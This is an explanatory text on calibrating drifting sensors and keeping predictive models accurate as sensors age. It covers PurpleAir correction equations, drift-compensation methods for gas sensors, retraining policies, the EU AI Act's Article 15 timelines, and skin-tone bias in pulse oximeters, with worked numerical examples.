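A sensor reads 14 when the true value is 10, and 46 when the true value is 50. The gain is the rise in the reading divided by the rise in the true value, and the offset is what remains:

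a = (46 − 14) / (50 − 10) = 0.8

b = 14 − 0.8 · 10 = 6

A later reading of 38 therefore means (38 − 6)/0.8 = 40.

Correcting a sensor after checking it at only one value can increase its error. A technician who tested this sensor only at 10 would find that it reads 4 too high and subtract 4 from every reading. The reading of 38 would then become 34, which is 6 below the true value instead of 2.

The two true values also need to be far apart. If noise makes the second reading 47 instead of 46, the technician gets a gain of 0.825 and an offset of 5.75, and corrects the reading of 38 to 39.1. If the second true value were 12 instead of 50, the same error of 1 would give a gain of 1.3 and an offset of 1, and the technician would correct the 38 to 28.5.

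A new calibration can also help correct past readings. If a sensor had a gain of 1 and no offset a year ago, and now has a gain of 0.8 and an offset of 6, a program can correct the readings from halfway through the year using a gain of 0.9 and an offset of 3. This method relies on both values having changed steadily, so the corrections will be wrong if the sensor changed all at once.

### Regression with humidity

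Technicians can't set outdoor pollution to known levels, so they calibrate a sensor by leaving it beside a reference instrument for weeks and fitting an equation to the paired readings. For particle sensors, the equation usually includes humidity, because particles swell in damp air.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses one such equation for PurpleAir sensors all over the country:

PM2.5 = 0.524 · reading − 0.0862 · humidity + 5.75

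The equation corrects a reading of 40 µg/m³ to 22.4 µg/m³ at 50% humidity and 19.8 µg/m³ at 80%. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, found that raw readings were about 40% too high and that the equation cut the typical error from 8 to 3 µg/m³. More complicated equations did little better.

The equation was fitted using PurpleAir's own humidity gauge, which sits in a warm case and reads roughly 10 to 24 percentage points too low, so a more accurate humidity value is the wrong input. If the true humidity is 18 points above the gauge's reading, using it lowers the estimate by about 1.6 µg/m³. Sylvester and colleagues saw almost exactly that shift in the Philadelphia test, where the new sensors' average error went from +0.67 to −0.90 µg/m³ when they used humidity from the airport.

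The humidity term can also add noise. *Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning* describes a 14-day test in Colorado. The correction reduced the average gap between sensors and reference from 3.62 to 2.03 µg/m³ but lowered their correlation from 0.85 to 0.64. Multiplying readings by a positive number and adding a constant can't change a correlation, so the humidity term must have lowered it. Humidity ranged from 12% to 69% during the test, enough to move the estimates by almost 5 µg/m³ regardless of particle concentration.

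A local equation does not always correct readings better than a national one. In West Philadelphia, the national equation had a typical error of 1.6 µg/m³, while two local corrections had errors of 2.4 and 2.5. That comparison is a little unfair to local calibration, because each local correction was a single multiplier with no humidity term. Sylvester and colleagues also cite work in the humid South and in Alaska where local equations did better. For Addis Ababa, *Improvement of Surface PM2.5 Diurnal Variation Simulations in East Africa* describes a local regression that includes temperature as well as humidity.

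### Wildfire smoke

In very thick smoke, the sensor's response is no longer a straight line, and the national equation gives values that are far too low. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, kept the old equation for raw readings below 570 and fitted a curve for readings of 611 and above:

PM2.5 = 0.000421 · reading² + 0.392 · reading + 3.44

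Between 570 and 611, the correction moves gradually from one equation to the other.

The difference matters for outdoor workers because California requires employers to have them wear respirators above 500 µg/m³. At a raw reading of about 716, the curve gives 500 µg/m³, but the old equation gives only 377 at 50% humidity. An employer relying on the old equation would not require respirators until the curve gave about 760 µg/m³.

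With the extended correction, the average bias stayed within 10% at the California limit and at every level where official health advice changes. On hourly averages, however, only 5 of the 15 smoke-affected sites individually met EPA's performance targets, compared with 12 of the 13 ordinary ones. Some of the scatter may reflect real differences in pollution between locations, since some sensors were up to 3 km from the monitor used to judge them. Only five sensors recorded anything above 500 µg/m³, so there is little data to support the correction above that level. EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data*, updated in August 2026, confirms that the public Fire and Smoke Map still uses the extended correction for PurpleAir readings.

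### The same equation on an old sensor

Neither equation has a term for the sensor's age. If a sensor loses 10% of its response, a raw reading of 40 becomes 36. Since raw PurpleAir readings are usually too high, 36 is probably more accurate. But the equation still corrects for the original excess, so the corrected value falls from 22.4 to 20.3.

The Philadelphia results fit this pattern. Before correction, the year-old sensors read 3.3 µg/m³ above the reference on average, and the new ones 4.7 µg/m³ above it. After correction, the year-old sensors read below the reference and were further from it than the new ones, though ageing may not be the only cause.

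Ageing would do the most damage where the smoke correction changes equations, because the corrected value there rises from 300 to 400 µg/m³ while the raw reading rises by only 41. If a sensor has lost 7% of its response, it reads 568 instead of 611, and the correction gives 299 instead of 400. Barkjohn and colleagues did not study ageing, but this case seems worth testing because many sensors on the map are now several years old.

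A more flexible equation doesn't solve the problem. deSouza and colleagues refitted the national equation to sensors of all ages and then tried nine other corrections, from simple regressions to machine learning. The errors changed with age in much the same way under all of them.

Sylvester and colleagues suggest that correcting the humidity reading first might extend a sensor's useful life. The correction nearly removed the old sensors' average bias, which went from −1.2 to −0.1 µg/m³. But it raised the new sensors' bias from 0.7 to 1.6, so it seems to have added about 1 µg/m³ to the estimates from both groups. The increase is also odd, because the humidity gauges read too dry. Correcting them should raise the humidity, which lowers the estimate in this equation. I would be wary of using the correction on this evidence.

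### Six months in one laboratory

In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested how well learned calibrations hold up indoors. From January 6 to July 6, 2026, they ran pairs of low-cost and reference sensors at five spots in a university laboratory, including one near a window and one near the entrance. The sensors measured carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, temperature, humidity and PM1 (particles smaller than 1 micrometre), and the team logged when people opened doors and windows.

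Besides a standard test with a reference at every spot, they set four harder ones. In the first, the model sees cheap readings from all five spots but reference readings from only one. In the second, it trains at one spot and has to work at the other four. The third trains on the first half of the record and tests on the last 40%, and the fourth looks only at periods affected by open doors or windows. These are the typical errors (RMSE) of the team's own model, a small neural network:

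| Test | CO (ppm) | CO₂ (ppm) | Temperature (°C) | Humidity (points) | PM1 (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at every spot | 4.80 | 8.65 | 2.11 | 4.89 | 8.34 |
| Reference at one spot | 4.69 | 8.45 | 4.30 | 6.78 | 8.74 |
| Moved to unseen spots | 7.56 | 9.68 | 4.51 | 8.21 | 8.85 |
| Window open | – | 17.60 | 5.55 | – | – |
| Door open | – | 15.51 | 5.78 | – | – |
| Long-term test: rise in error | 24.6% | 37.0% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 57.2% |

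For the long-term test, the team divided the last 40% of the record into four periods and compared the error in the last period with the error in the first. The error rose by 24.6% to 57.2%, which is fast for periods less than two months apart. The seven other models mostly did worse, and one model's error on PM1 rose by 108.8%.

Yun and colleagues attribute the rise to gradual changes in the sensors, but the season changed too. The models were trained on data from winter and early spring and tested on data from late April to early July, when the laboratory was probably warmer and better ventilated.

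The reference sensors are a bigger weakness. The team labeled sensors "low-cost" or "reference" by price, but even the reference sensors are inexpensive. The particle reference, for example, is closely related to the counters inside a PurpleAir monitor. The errors therefore measure disagreement between two cheap sensors, either of which may have drifted. For carbon monoxide, the typical error in the standard test was about as large as the average reference reading of 4.1 to 4.8 ppm.

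### Help from neighbouring sensors

A network can share a few reference instruments among many sensors. In *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data*, Yin, Gersey and Zhang (2025) trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on data from 34 sensors in Antwerp. The model used each sensor's particle reading, temperature, humidity, latitude and longitude to predict corrections for the whole network.

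The typical error was 5.2 µg/m³ on held-out data from Antwerp and 250.7 when the team applied the same model to Oslo. All of Oslo lies beyond the last cut-off that a tree could learn from Antwerp's coordinates. A short round of further training on Oslo data cut the error to 6.5. Adding two new sensors to a network the model had already been trained on raised the error to as much as 24.9, and further training reduced it to 6.4.

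The method still needs reference readings at the start and whenever the network grows. It assumes that sensors near each other have similar errors, which is reasonable for errors caused by weather but less so for those caused by a dirty fan. The paper describes the reference reading as a baseline for training but also lists it among the model's input variables. If the model also received it during the tests, the tests were much too easy.

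Dalbah, Worring and Hsu (2025), in *Veli*, do without reference readings in training. Their neural network takes the readings of ten nearby sensors at one hour and splits each into an estimate of the true pollution and an estimate of the sensor's error. They trained it on 99 Dutch sites and compared its output with official stations in five cities. The numbers are average absolute errors in µg/m³:

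| City | Average of raw readings | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 24.77 | 5.25 |
| Rotterdam | 21.27 | 3.36 |
| Amsterdam | 11.34 | 3.73 |
| IJmuiden | 4.02 | 3.44 |
| Nijmegen | 2.82 | 3.06 |

The correction helps a lot where the sensors were bad, but in Nijmegen, where they were good, it made the readings slightly less accurate. When all ten sensors read high together, there is no way to determine from the readings how much of the excess is real, so the network relies on what it learned about typical sites. Its estimates tend to be too low, which is worse for health warnings than being too high. Dalbah and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the absence of true values in training. The network also treats every hour separately, so it can't use a sensor's history to recognize slow drift.

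### Passing a calibration along

A sensor on a bus can be calibrated when it passes a reference station and then used to calibrate the fixed sensors along its route. This assumes that each pair of instruments measures the same air when they are compared, and that the bus's sensor doesn't change between comparisons.

A bus at 30 km/h covers the 200 metres around a station in 24 seconds, but a PurpleAir sensor reports only one value every two minutes. The operator therefore has to collect data from many passes, preferably on both clean and dirty days, because a gain estimated from a narrow range of pollution levels is unreliable.

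Errors then build up from one sensor to the next. If each hand-over adds an independent random error of 1 µg/m³ to the offset, the typical error after k hand-overs is √k µg/m³, or 2 µg/m³ after four. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the bus always passes in the heat of the afternoon, they add up to 4 µg/m³ after four hand-overs.

The gain suffers in a less obvious way. As in Choi's air-sensor example, the best estimate from a noisy reading leans towards the average. If a share λ of the variation in each sensor's readings is real and the rest is independent noise, ordinary regression shrinks every departure from the average by a factor of λ. A second sensor calibrated against the first one's estimates shrinks them again, so after k steps

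estimated peak = λᵏ · true peak

where both peaks are heights above the average. With λ = 0.9, a peak of 20 µg/m³ appears as 18 at the first sensor and about 13 at the fourth. Averaging many readings before fitting raises λ and slows the loss, and so does a fitting method that allows for noise in both instruments.

There is little field evidence for such calibration chains. Dalbah and colleagues describe a 2019 study that used a sensor beside a reference station to calibrate others elsewhere. The results were promising, but the study covered only seven sensors over ten months in controlled settings.

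### Blind calibration

Blind calibration replaces the reference instrument with a mathematical assumption, namely that the true values at all the sensors follow a known pattern. Take three thermometers spaced evenly through a uniform wall. In steady conditions, the temperature changes in a straight line from the inside to the outside, so the true values satisfy

z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ = 0

If the thermometers read 20, 15.5 and 10 °C, the same sum gives −1, and that must come from their offsets:

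b₁ − 2b₂ + b₃ = −1

The middle thermometer may read 0.5 °C too high, or one of the other two may read 1 °C too low. One equation cannot determine three offsets, so the engineer needs two more facts, such as two thermometers known to be right. If all three read 1 °C too high, the sum is zero and the equation does not reveal the error.

*On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (2022) gives the general form. The true signals from N sensors lie in a subspace of dimension r, so r numbers are enough to describe all N true values at any moment (in the wall, r is 2). The readings then supply N − r equations for N offsets, and the other r constraints must come from elsewhere. With enough data and known noise, a program can choose those constraints to suit the data, but no choice reveals an offset pattern that looks like a possible true signal.

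Similarly, the readings alone cannot determine the overall scale of the gains. Doubling every true value and halving every gain leaves the readings unchanged, so *Through the Haze* (2016) fixes the average gain at 1. If a whole network has lost 20% of its sensitivity, the method will not detect the loss.

The pattern may also be wrong. A program can learn it from past data, but if a new road or wall changes how the true values are related, blind calibration would "correct" accurate sensors to fit the old pattern.

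### How often to recalibrate

The simplest way to set the time between sensor checks is to divide the error that users can tolerate by the rate of drift. For the pH sensors that drifted by 25 or 75 mV a year in treated urine, a tolerance of 0.1 pH units allows about twelve weeks at the lower rate and four at the higher. For PurpleAir sensors and a tolerance of 1 µg/m³, the interval is about eight years at the average rate that deSouza and colleagues measured and 13 months at their rate for hot, humid places. It falls to six months if ageing explains the whole difference between old and new sensors in Philadelphia. Because these rates differ so much, an operator should check a few sensors early and set the interval from the results. deSouza and colleagues suggest servicing after about four years, or three in hot, dry climates.

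Recalibrating too often is also a mistake, because every calibration has its own error. Two weeks beside a reference instrument might determine a sensor's offset to within 1 µg/m³. If the sensor has drifted by only 0.3 µg/m³, the new calibration would probably be worse than the old one.

Cost comes in when visits are expensive. Let a visit cost V, let drift grow by d a year, and let each unit of error cost h for every year it lasts. With visits T years apart, the average error is dT/2, so the yearly cost is

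V/T + h·d·T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2V / (h·d))

If a visit to the heated building costs €100, its thermometer drifts by 1 °C a year, and each degree of error wastes €200 of heat a year, the best interval between visits is one year. If the thermometer drifted four times as fast, the best interval would only halve. The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error, so it doesn't suit a glucose alarm, where a small extra error can mean a missed emergency.

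For cheap sensors, most of V is labour. A PurpleAir cost between $230 and $260 in 2022, and a technician's trip to collect one, run it beside a reference and put it back could easily cost more. Okorn and colleagues quote Ron Cohen, a speaker at the NASA workshop, as saying that measurements with such sensors are "only low cost if labor costs are driven lower as well". Workshop participants named the lack of continuing money for labour as a major obstacle for schools and community groups. Dalbah and colleagues note that drift in many deployed sensors goes uncorrected.

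Replacing an old sensor can therefore be cheaper than recalibrating it. The new sensor should run beside the old one for a few weeks before anyone removes the old one. Otherwise, a sudden shift in the readings could come from either the change of sensor or a change in the air.

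## Can a model be built or updated to withstand drift?

Calibration corrects sensor readings without changing the model. Engineers can also change the model, either by training it so that drift does less harm or by updating it once drift has begun.

### Training with simulated faults

One precaution is to add random offsets to the readings during training while keeping the correct answers unchanged. Take a linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and give each sensor an independent random offset with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The training program then minimizes

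average squared error on clean readings + τ² · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The second term penalizes large weights. With τ = 1 °C, the penalty is 15.25 for the earlier pair of outdoor thermometer weights, −3 and +2.5, and 0.125 for weights of −0.25 and −0.25. Both pairs fit clean records equally well, so the program would choose the second pair, which makes the model much less sensitive to drift in one thermometer.

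This does not reduce the error from drift that both thermometers share. If both read b too high, the error is (w₁ + w₂) · b. The weights of every model that is accurate on clean data add up to −0.5, so all such models have the same error, −0.5b.

The training also makes the model somewhat less accurate while the sensors are still accurate. Suppose the building has a single thermometer, outdoor temperatures have a standard deviation of 6 °C, and the engineer trains with τ = 2 °C. The best weight shrinks from −0.5 to −0.45. On a day 12 °C colder than average, the model then predicts 0.6 kW too little, even with a perfect thermometer.

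Hiding a random sensor in each training example prepares a model for missing readings. This helps against drift only if someone notices the drift and disconnects the sensor. There is also little evidence on how much it helps. *LDAC-Net*, a neural network for recognizing smells, is trained with one sensor channel hidden at random, but no published test compares the network with and without this step, so how much hiding a channel contributes is unknown.

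### Features that cancel slow drift

Differencing replaces each reading with its change over a fixed lag, k. Under the measurement model,

x(t) − x(t − k) = a · [z(t) − z(t − k)] + [b(t) − b(t − k)] + noise

Subtracting an earlier reading from the current one removes a constant offset. If the offset grows steadily by 2 °C a year and the lag is one day, only about 0.005 °C of it remains. Any gain error remains, and the noise grows by a factor of √2 because each difference contains two random errors.

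Differencing removes the level of the signal along with the offset. A steady −10 °C and a steady 10 °C both give a difference of zero, although the heated building needs 10 kW more in the first case. Adding up the differences would recover the temperature only from a trusted starting value, and it would also bring back the drift. Differencing therefore suits tasks where the answer depends on how a signal changes, such as recognizing a gas from how sensors respond to it.

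Standardizing a window of readings means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes any constant offset and any constant positive gain, but it also removes the level of the signal and the size of its swings.

LDAC-Net, published in August 2026, is designed to recover part of what these steps discard. It standardizes each channel, and a small sub-network then uses the original mean and standard deviation to rescale and shift the result. Next, the model calculates differences over several lags, keeps the undifferenced signal, and learns a weight for each. The sub-network can also reintroduce drift, because the original mean contains the offset.

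The researchers tested it on the one-year electronic-nose recordings by Wörner and colleagues, using the earliest days for training and the latest for testing. The task was to identify one of three substances, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on raw readings | Accuracy after differencing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Convolutional | 59.2% | 62.6% |
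| LSTM | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Transformer | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| LDAC-Net | 70.6% | – |

The fairest comparison is with the best differenced model, which scored 62.6% and reduces LDAC-Net's lead from 11.4 points to 8.0. On macro-F1, which weights each substance equally, the lead is only 3.0 points. The fixed daily order of samples in these recordings could have helped any of the models. Even so, LDAC-Net got almost three in ten answers wrong within a year.

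The level of the signal mattered a lot in a second dataset, which contains recordings of 50 foods, herbs and spices, each made on six different days. LDAC-Net identified them with 68.2% accuracy on days it had not trained on. Accuracy fell to 54.2% without the sub-network that restores the level, and to 62.3% without differencing. The 68.2% is probably a little high, because the researchers compared window lengths and sets of lags on the same test days and mention no separate data for choosing them.

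### Combining classifiers from different dates

No fixed set of features cancels every change, so most research on gas sensors has tried to update the model. An early method came from Alexander Vergara's group, together with the 36-month dataset, in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). It works in four steps:

1. Collect a new batch of labelled measurements.
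2. Train a new classifier on that batch, and keep all the old ones.
3. Give each classifier a weight based on its accuracy on recent data.
4. For each later measurement, add up the weights behind each gas and choose the gas with the highest total.

Suppose three classifiers, from oldest to newest, were right in 50%, 70% and 95% of recent cases, and their votes are weighted in proportion to those figures. If the two older ones predict "acetone" and the newest predicts "ethanol", acetone wins by 120 to 95, even though the newest classifier is by far the most reliable. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* describes a variant that weights each classifier in inverse proportion to its error rate. The error rates here are 50%, 30% and 5%, so the weights are 2, 3.3 and 20, and ethanol wins by 20 to 5.3.

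The group reported that its ensemble coped well with drift and outperformed the methods it was compared with. But both versions set the weights for the next batch from data that is already out of date. Liu and Tang (2013) instead fitted curves to the weights to predict future weights, which should work if the sensors age smoothly. All these methods also need a fresh labelled batch for each new classifier, which is rarely available for sensors in the field.

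### Adapting without labels

Domain adaptation transforms old labelled readings and new unlabelled ones until their distributions match, then trains a classifier on the transformed old readings. One such method, DRCA, finds the direction in which the average reading has moved and removes that direction from the data. Another, LDSP, also tries to keep the classes apart.

Zheng and Paiva tested DRCA and LDSP on the 36-month dataset with a logistic regression that had labels only for batch 1, which covers the first two months. Both methods did much better than no adaptation, especially on batches 5 to 7. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy on the test batches, so the results are optimistic.

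They also tried subtracting each batch's own average from its readings. This held accuracy at 70–75% until batch 6 and gave the best results of any method on batches 4 to 7, but it did much worse afterwards. It may have worked early on because much of the drift up to then was a shift in the averages.

Like optimal transport, matching averages assumes that the sensors caused the change. In the heated building, a January that was really 3 °C colder would look normal, and the predictions would be 1.5 kW too low. The same error is possible with the gas data, because toluene makes up a sixth of batch 1 and is absent from batches 3 to 5. Subtracting the average still worked well on batches 4 and 5, so drift probably had a larger effect there than the changed mix of gases.

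### Asking for a few labels

In active learning, a program chooses which new cases a person should label. Sun, Sun and Yan (2022), in *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation*, scored each new measurement by how much several classifiers disagreed about it and how far it lay from the old data. An expert labelled the measurements with the highest scores, and the program retrained the model on the old data plus these new examples.

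The table shows accuracy on the 36-month dataset, with batch 1 as the original training data.

| New labels per batch | Average over batches 2–10 | Batch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 42.3% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 70.2% | 53.1% |
| 30 | 77.4% | 54.7% |
| 50 | 84.5% | 58.4% |

The averages exaggerate the benefit because the program picks difficult measurements to label, and these are then removed from the test set. Batch 4 has only 161 measurements, and the uncorrected model gets 105 of them (65.2%) right. If the program picked 50 of the 56 that the model gets wrong, accuracy on the rest would be 94.6% without any learning. The reported accuracy with 50 labels is 92.8%. The program's selection is surely less accurate than that, but some of the gain in small batches must come from the easier test.

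Batch 10 is a better guide, since 50 measurements are a tiny part of its 3,600. Accuracy there rose by 27 points, a large gain for so few labels, but the model was still wrong four times in ten. Even this result may be optimistic, because Sun and colleagues set the balance between the two scores separately for each batch, at values from 0.13 to 0.98, and an operator would not know which value to choose.

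It is also unclear how much the selection contributed, because the comparison includes no model with 30 randomly chosen labels. Three simpler selection rules averaged 65–66%, less than the 69.6% of CDSL, a domain-adaptation method that needs no additional labels.

Active learning is also harder to use with gas sensors because it usually picks cases to label from a stored pool. An expert can label a stored image months later, but a gas will have dispersed by then. The operator would have to take a reference measurement while the gas is still present, or keep a physical sample, as a technician can with water.

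### Learning from one reading at a time

Some methods update the model after every reading, without labels. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) uses two networks of simulated nerve cells that communicate in brief pulses. The first turns the readings into a pattern of pulses and adjusts its connections as new readings arrive. The second, called a reservoir, has fixed internal connections and an adjustable output for each gas. The program treats the output with the strongest response as the correct answer and strengthens the connections that produced it.

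Their main tests, published in August 2026, were controlled simulations of a 36-channel array with five gases. The networks trained on the first 10 of 50 stages and then adapted on their own, while the sensors drifted gradually or at random, failed, or changed abruptly. The full system was the most accurate throughout. It also outperformed a reservoir alone with the same total number of cells, so its advantage did not come simply from size.

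But every stage contained exactly one sample of each gas, which may help keep all five outputs in use. A factory sensor, by contrast, might be exposed only to clean air for weeks. Dong and colleagues also tested the system on the real 36-month dataset, but for each method they report only the gas it recognized best, which shows little about performance on all six.

### How updating fails

A model that retrains on its own answers can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose one gas gives readings near 10 and another near 20, and the model separates them at 15. If both readings rise by 1 each month and the model retrains monthly, the boundary can follow them. If both rise by 6 between updates, the first gas reads about 16 and the model labels it as the second. Retraining on that label teaches the model to classify 16 as the second gas.

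Zheng and Paiva saw a failure of this kind on real data when they tried self-training, in which the program adds its own predictions to the training set as labels. It did worse than no adaptation, even when they accepted only predictions with at least 99% confidence. The confidence threshold may have failed because of extreme readings. After scaling, every feature in batch 1 lay between 0 and 1, but batch 2 had values from −57.8 to 2,624. Logistic regression can give predictions nearly 100% confidence on inputs that far from its training data, even when the predictions are wrong.

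This is stronger evidence about self-taught updates than the simulations by Dong and colleagues, because it comes from real ageing and includes every gas. But it covers only one simple classifier, and the batches were often months apart. Frequent small updates might do better.

With true labels, a model can still adapt to a broken sensor. Suppose the heated building's outdoor thermometer reads 2 °C too high and the heat meter is accurate. Retraining turns the correct relation into

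heat = 0.5 · (23 − reading)

instead of 0.5 · (21 − reading). The predictions are right again until a technician replaces the thermometer, and from then on they are 1 kW too high. If the old thermometer was stuck at one value, the retrained model has learned to ignore it and will go on ignoring the new one. Operators can reduce this risk by recording which sensor supplied each reading and by keeping the earlier version of the model for use after a repair.

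Updating can also erase what a model learned about conditions that later return. By May, a heating model that trains only on the last 30 days will have no hard frost in its training data. In the 36-month gas dataset, batch 5 has no toluene, so a model trained only on that batch can't identify it. Toluene accounts for 467 of the 2,300 measurements in batch 6, so the model's accuracy on batch 6 can't exceed 79.7%.

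Keeping old records in the training set or old classifiers in an ensemble is only a partial remedy when a sensor drifts. Frost returns each winter, but the thermometer that recorded it three years ago had a different offset then. Old records are most useful after someone has corrected them for the sensor's drift since they were made.

### When to retrain

Retraining on a schedule is simple and can deal with drift that is too slow to trigger an alarm. But it wastes money when nothing has changed, and each retraining risks teaching the model from a bad sensor's data. Retraining only after an alarm avoids some of these problems, but false alarms would still cause needless retraining, slightly more than once a year with the earlier CUSUM settings (a threshold of 4 and one error a day).

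A third policy is to retrain when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

monthly saving × months the new model stays better > cost of retraining

If a new heating model costs €40 and saves €10 per month of heating, it has to stay better than the old one for more than four of those months to save money overall. An operator who gets a drift alarm in April therefore has a reason to wait until autumn to replace the model. To estimate the saving, the operator can train a candidate on recent labels, leaving out the newest, and then compare both models on the newest labels. Also testing the candidate on stored records of cold snaps would show whether it still predicts well in those conditions.

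In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared some of these policies on 1.35 million loans, using yearly data from 2010 to 2018. One model never changed. Another kept its ranking of borrowers, but its probabilities were adjusted each year to fit the previous year's outcomes. A third was retrained every year on the last three years of data.

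The alternative was a rule based on the amount of drift. It does nothing after small changes, adjusts the model's probabilities after moderate ones if they have become inaccurate, and retrains the model after severe ones. The best-balanced version cut the cost by about 73% compared with yearly retraining and was steadier from year to year, though the model ranked borrowers modestly less well.

Rahman and Tabassum assumed rather than measured the costs. They assigned 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each adjustment of the probabilities, so yearly retraining cost 45 units over nine years. A saving of 73% leaves about 12 units, enough to retrain the model and adjust the probabilities twice each.

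A bigger problem is that Rahman and Tabassum used hindsight that an operator in 2010 could not have had. They took the rule's candidate limits from the drift they observed over the same nine years, then picked a version by its results in those years. Their measure of stability is also questionable, because it counts every yearly change in performance, including improvements, and ignores how good the model is.

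Loan data also lack the main problem with sensor data, because repayment records eventually provide an independent check on the model's predictions and there is no physical sensor to replace. The study supports the idea that selective updates can save money, but it gives no reason to expect the same saving in a sensor network. It also did not test a policy based on estimated benefit.

### Rules for models that change after release

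Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Their instructions must state how accurate they are. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make them robust.

Developers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would apply to a heating controller that retrains on records shaped by its own wrong actions, if the law classed the controller as high-risk.

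Article 15 doesn't specify how much accuracy a system may lose before it stops being consistent. It calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology authorities and others. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could fill the gap, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

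The requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them, and according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in critical infrastructure as an example of a high-risk use.
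- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A program that only makes a building's heating more efficient does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly.

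A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage owners of older systems from making a major update, even when drift has made one necessary.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

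For a glucose monitor, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on data from new production batches, as long as each version still detects a stated share of low-glucose episodes. A change outside the plan, such as a new use for the device, would generally need a new review.

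## Do sensing systems measure some people and places worse?

A monitor that is accurate on average can still serve one group of people badly. A fairness gap is the difference in a performance measure between two groups. If the measure is the share of real cases that a monitor misses, the gap is

gap = P(no alarm | real case, group A) − P(no alarm | real case, group B)

A sensing system can be judged by whether it works equally well for different groups, which may be kinds of people or kinds of neighbourhood. *(Un)fair devices* (2023), a review of research on personal sensors, calls this group fairness. Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly. The choice of error measure affects which group appears worse served, because the same monitor can miss more cases in one group and raise more false alarms in the other.

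Sensing systems can measure some people and places worse because a sensor responds differently to different bodies, because some places have no sensor nearby, or because owners maintain their sensors better in some places than in others. The first two problems can occur without drift. A newly calibrated sensor can misread dark skin, and a street without a sensor has no readings that could drift. Poor maintenance, however, lets drift go uncorrected.

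### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two in different proportions from blood that doesn't, so software can estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can distort the estimate.

During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England supplied fingertip oximeters for use at home. It advised patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of the supplied models on 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. Staff noted readings from two of the oximeters on each patient's fingers just before taking a routine blood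 sample, and a laboratory analyser then measured the sample's true oxygen saturation. This produced 11,018 pairs of values. The team measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin, depending on the oximeter model. The oximeters also missed low saturation more often in patients with dark skin. When true saturation was 92% or lower, they read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. The gap ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points across oximeter models.

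A 1-point offset can do this because many patients have saturations close to the limit. Suppose an oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points and are, on average, correct for light skin but 1 point too high for dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reading above 94% when the truth is 92% (missed case) | 16% | 31% |
| Chance of a reading of 94% or lower when the truth is 96% (false alarm) | 16% | 7% |
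| Typical error (root mean square) | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

The chance of a missed case nearly doubles while the typical error hardly changes. Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in their patients. False alarms were rarer in patients with darker skin, and overall accuracy did not vary consistently with skin tone.

If the difference were a constant offset, a higher alarm level for patients with dark skin would remove it. But the AUC also tended to fall with darker skin, and a constant offset within a group doesn't affect the AUC. So the readings may carry less information for these patients, although the AUC also depends on how many patients in each group were close to the limit.

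Miss rates also depended heavily on the oximeter used. The lowest rate for dark skin (7.6%) was well below the highest for light skin (26.9%). This partly reflects a trade-off, since an oximeter that reads low for everyone misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

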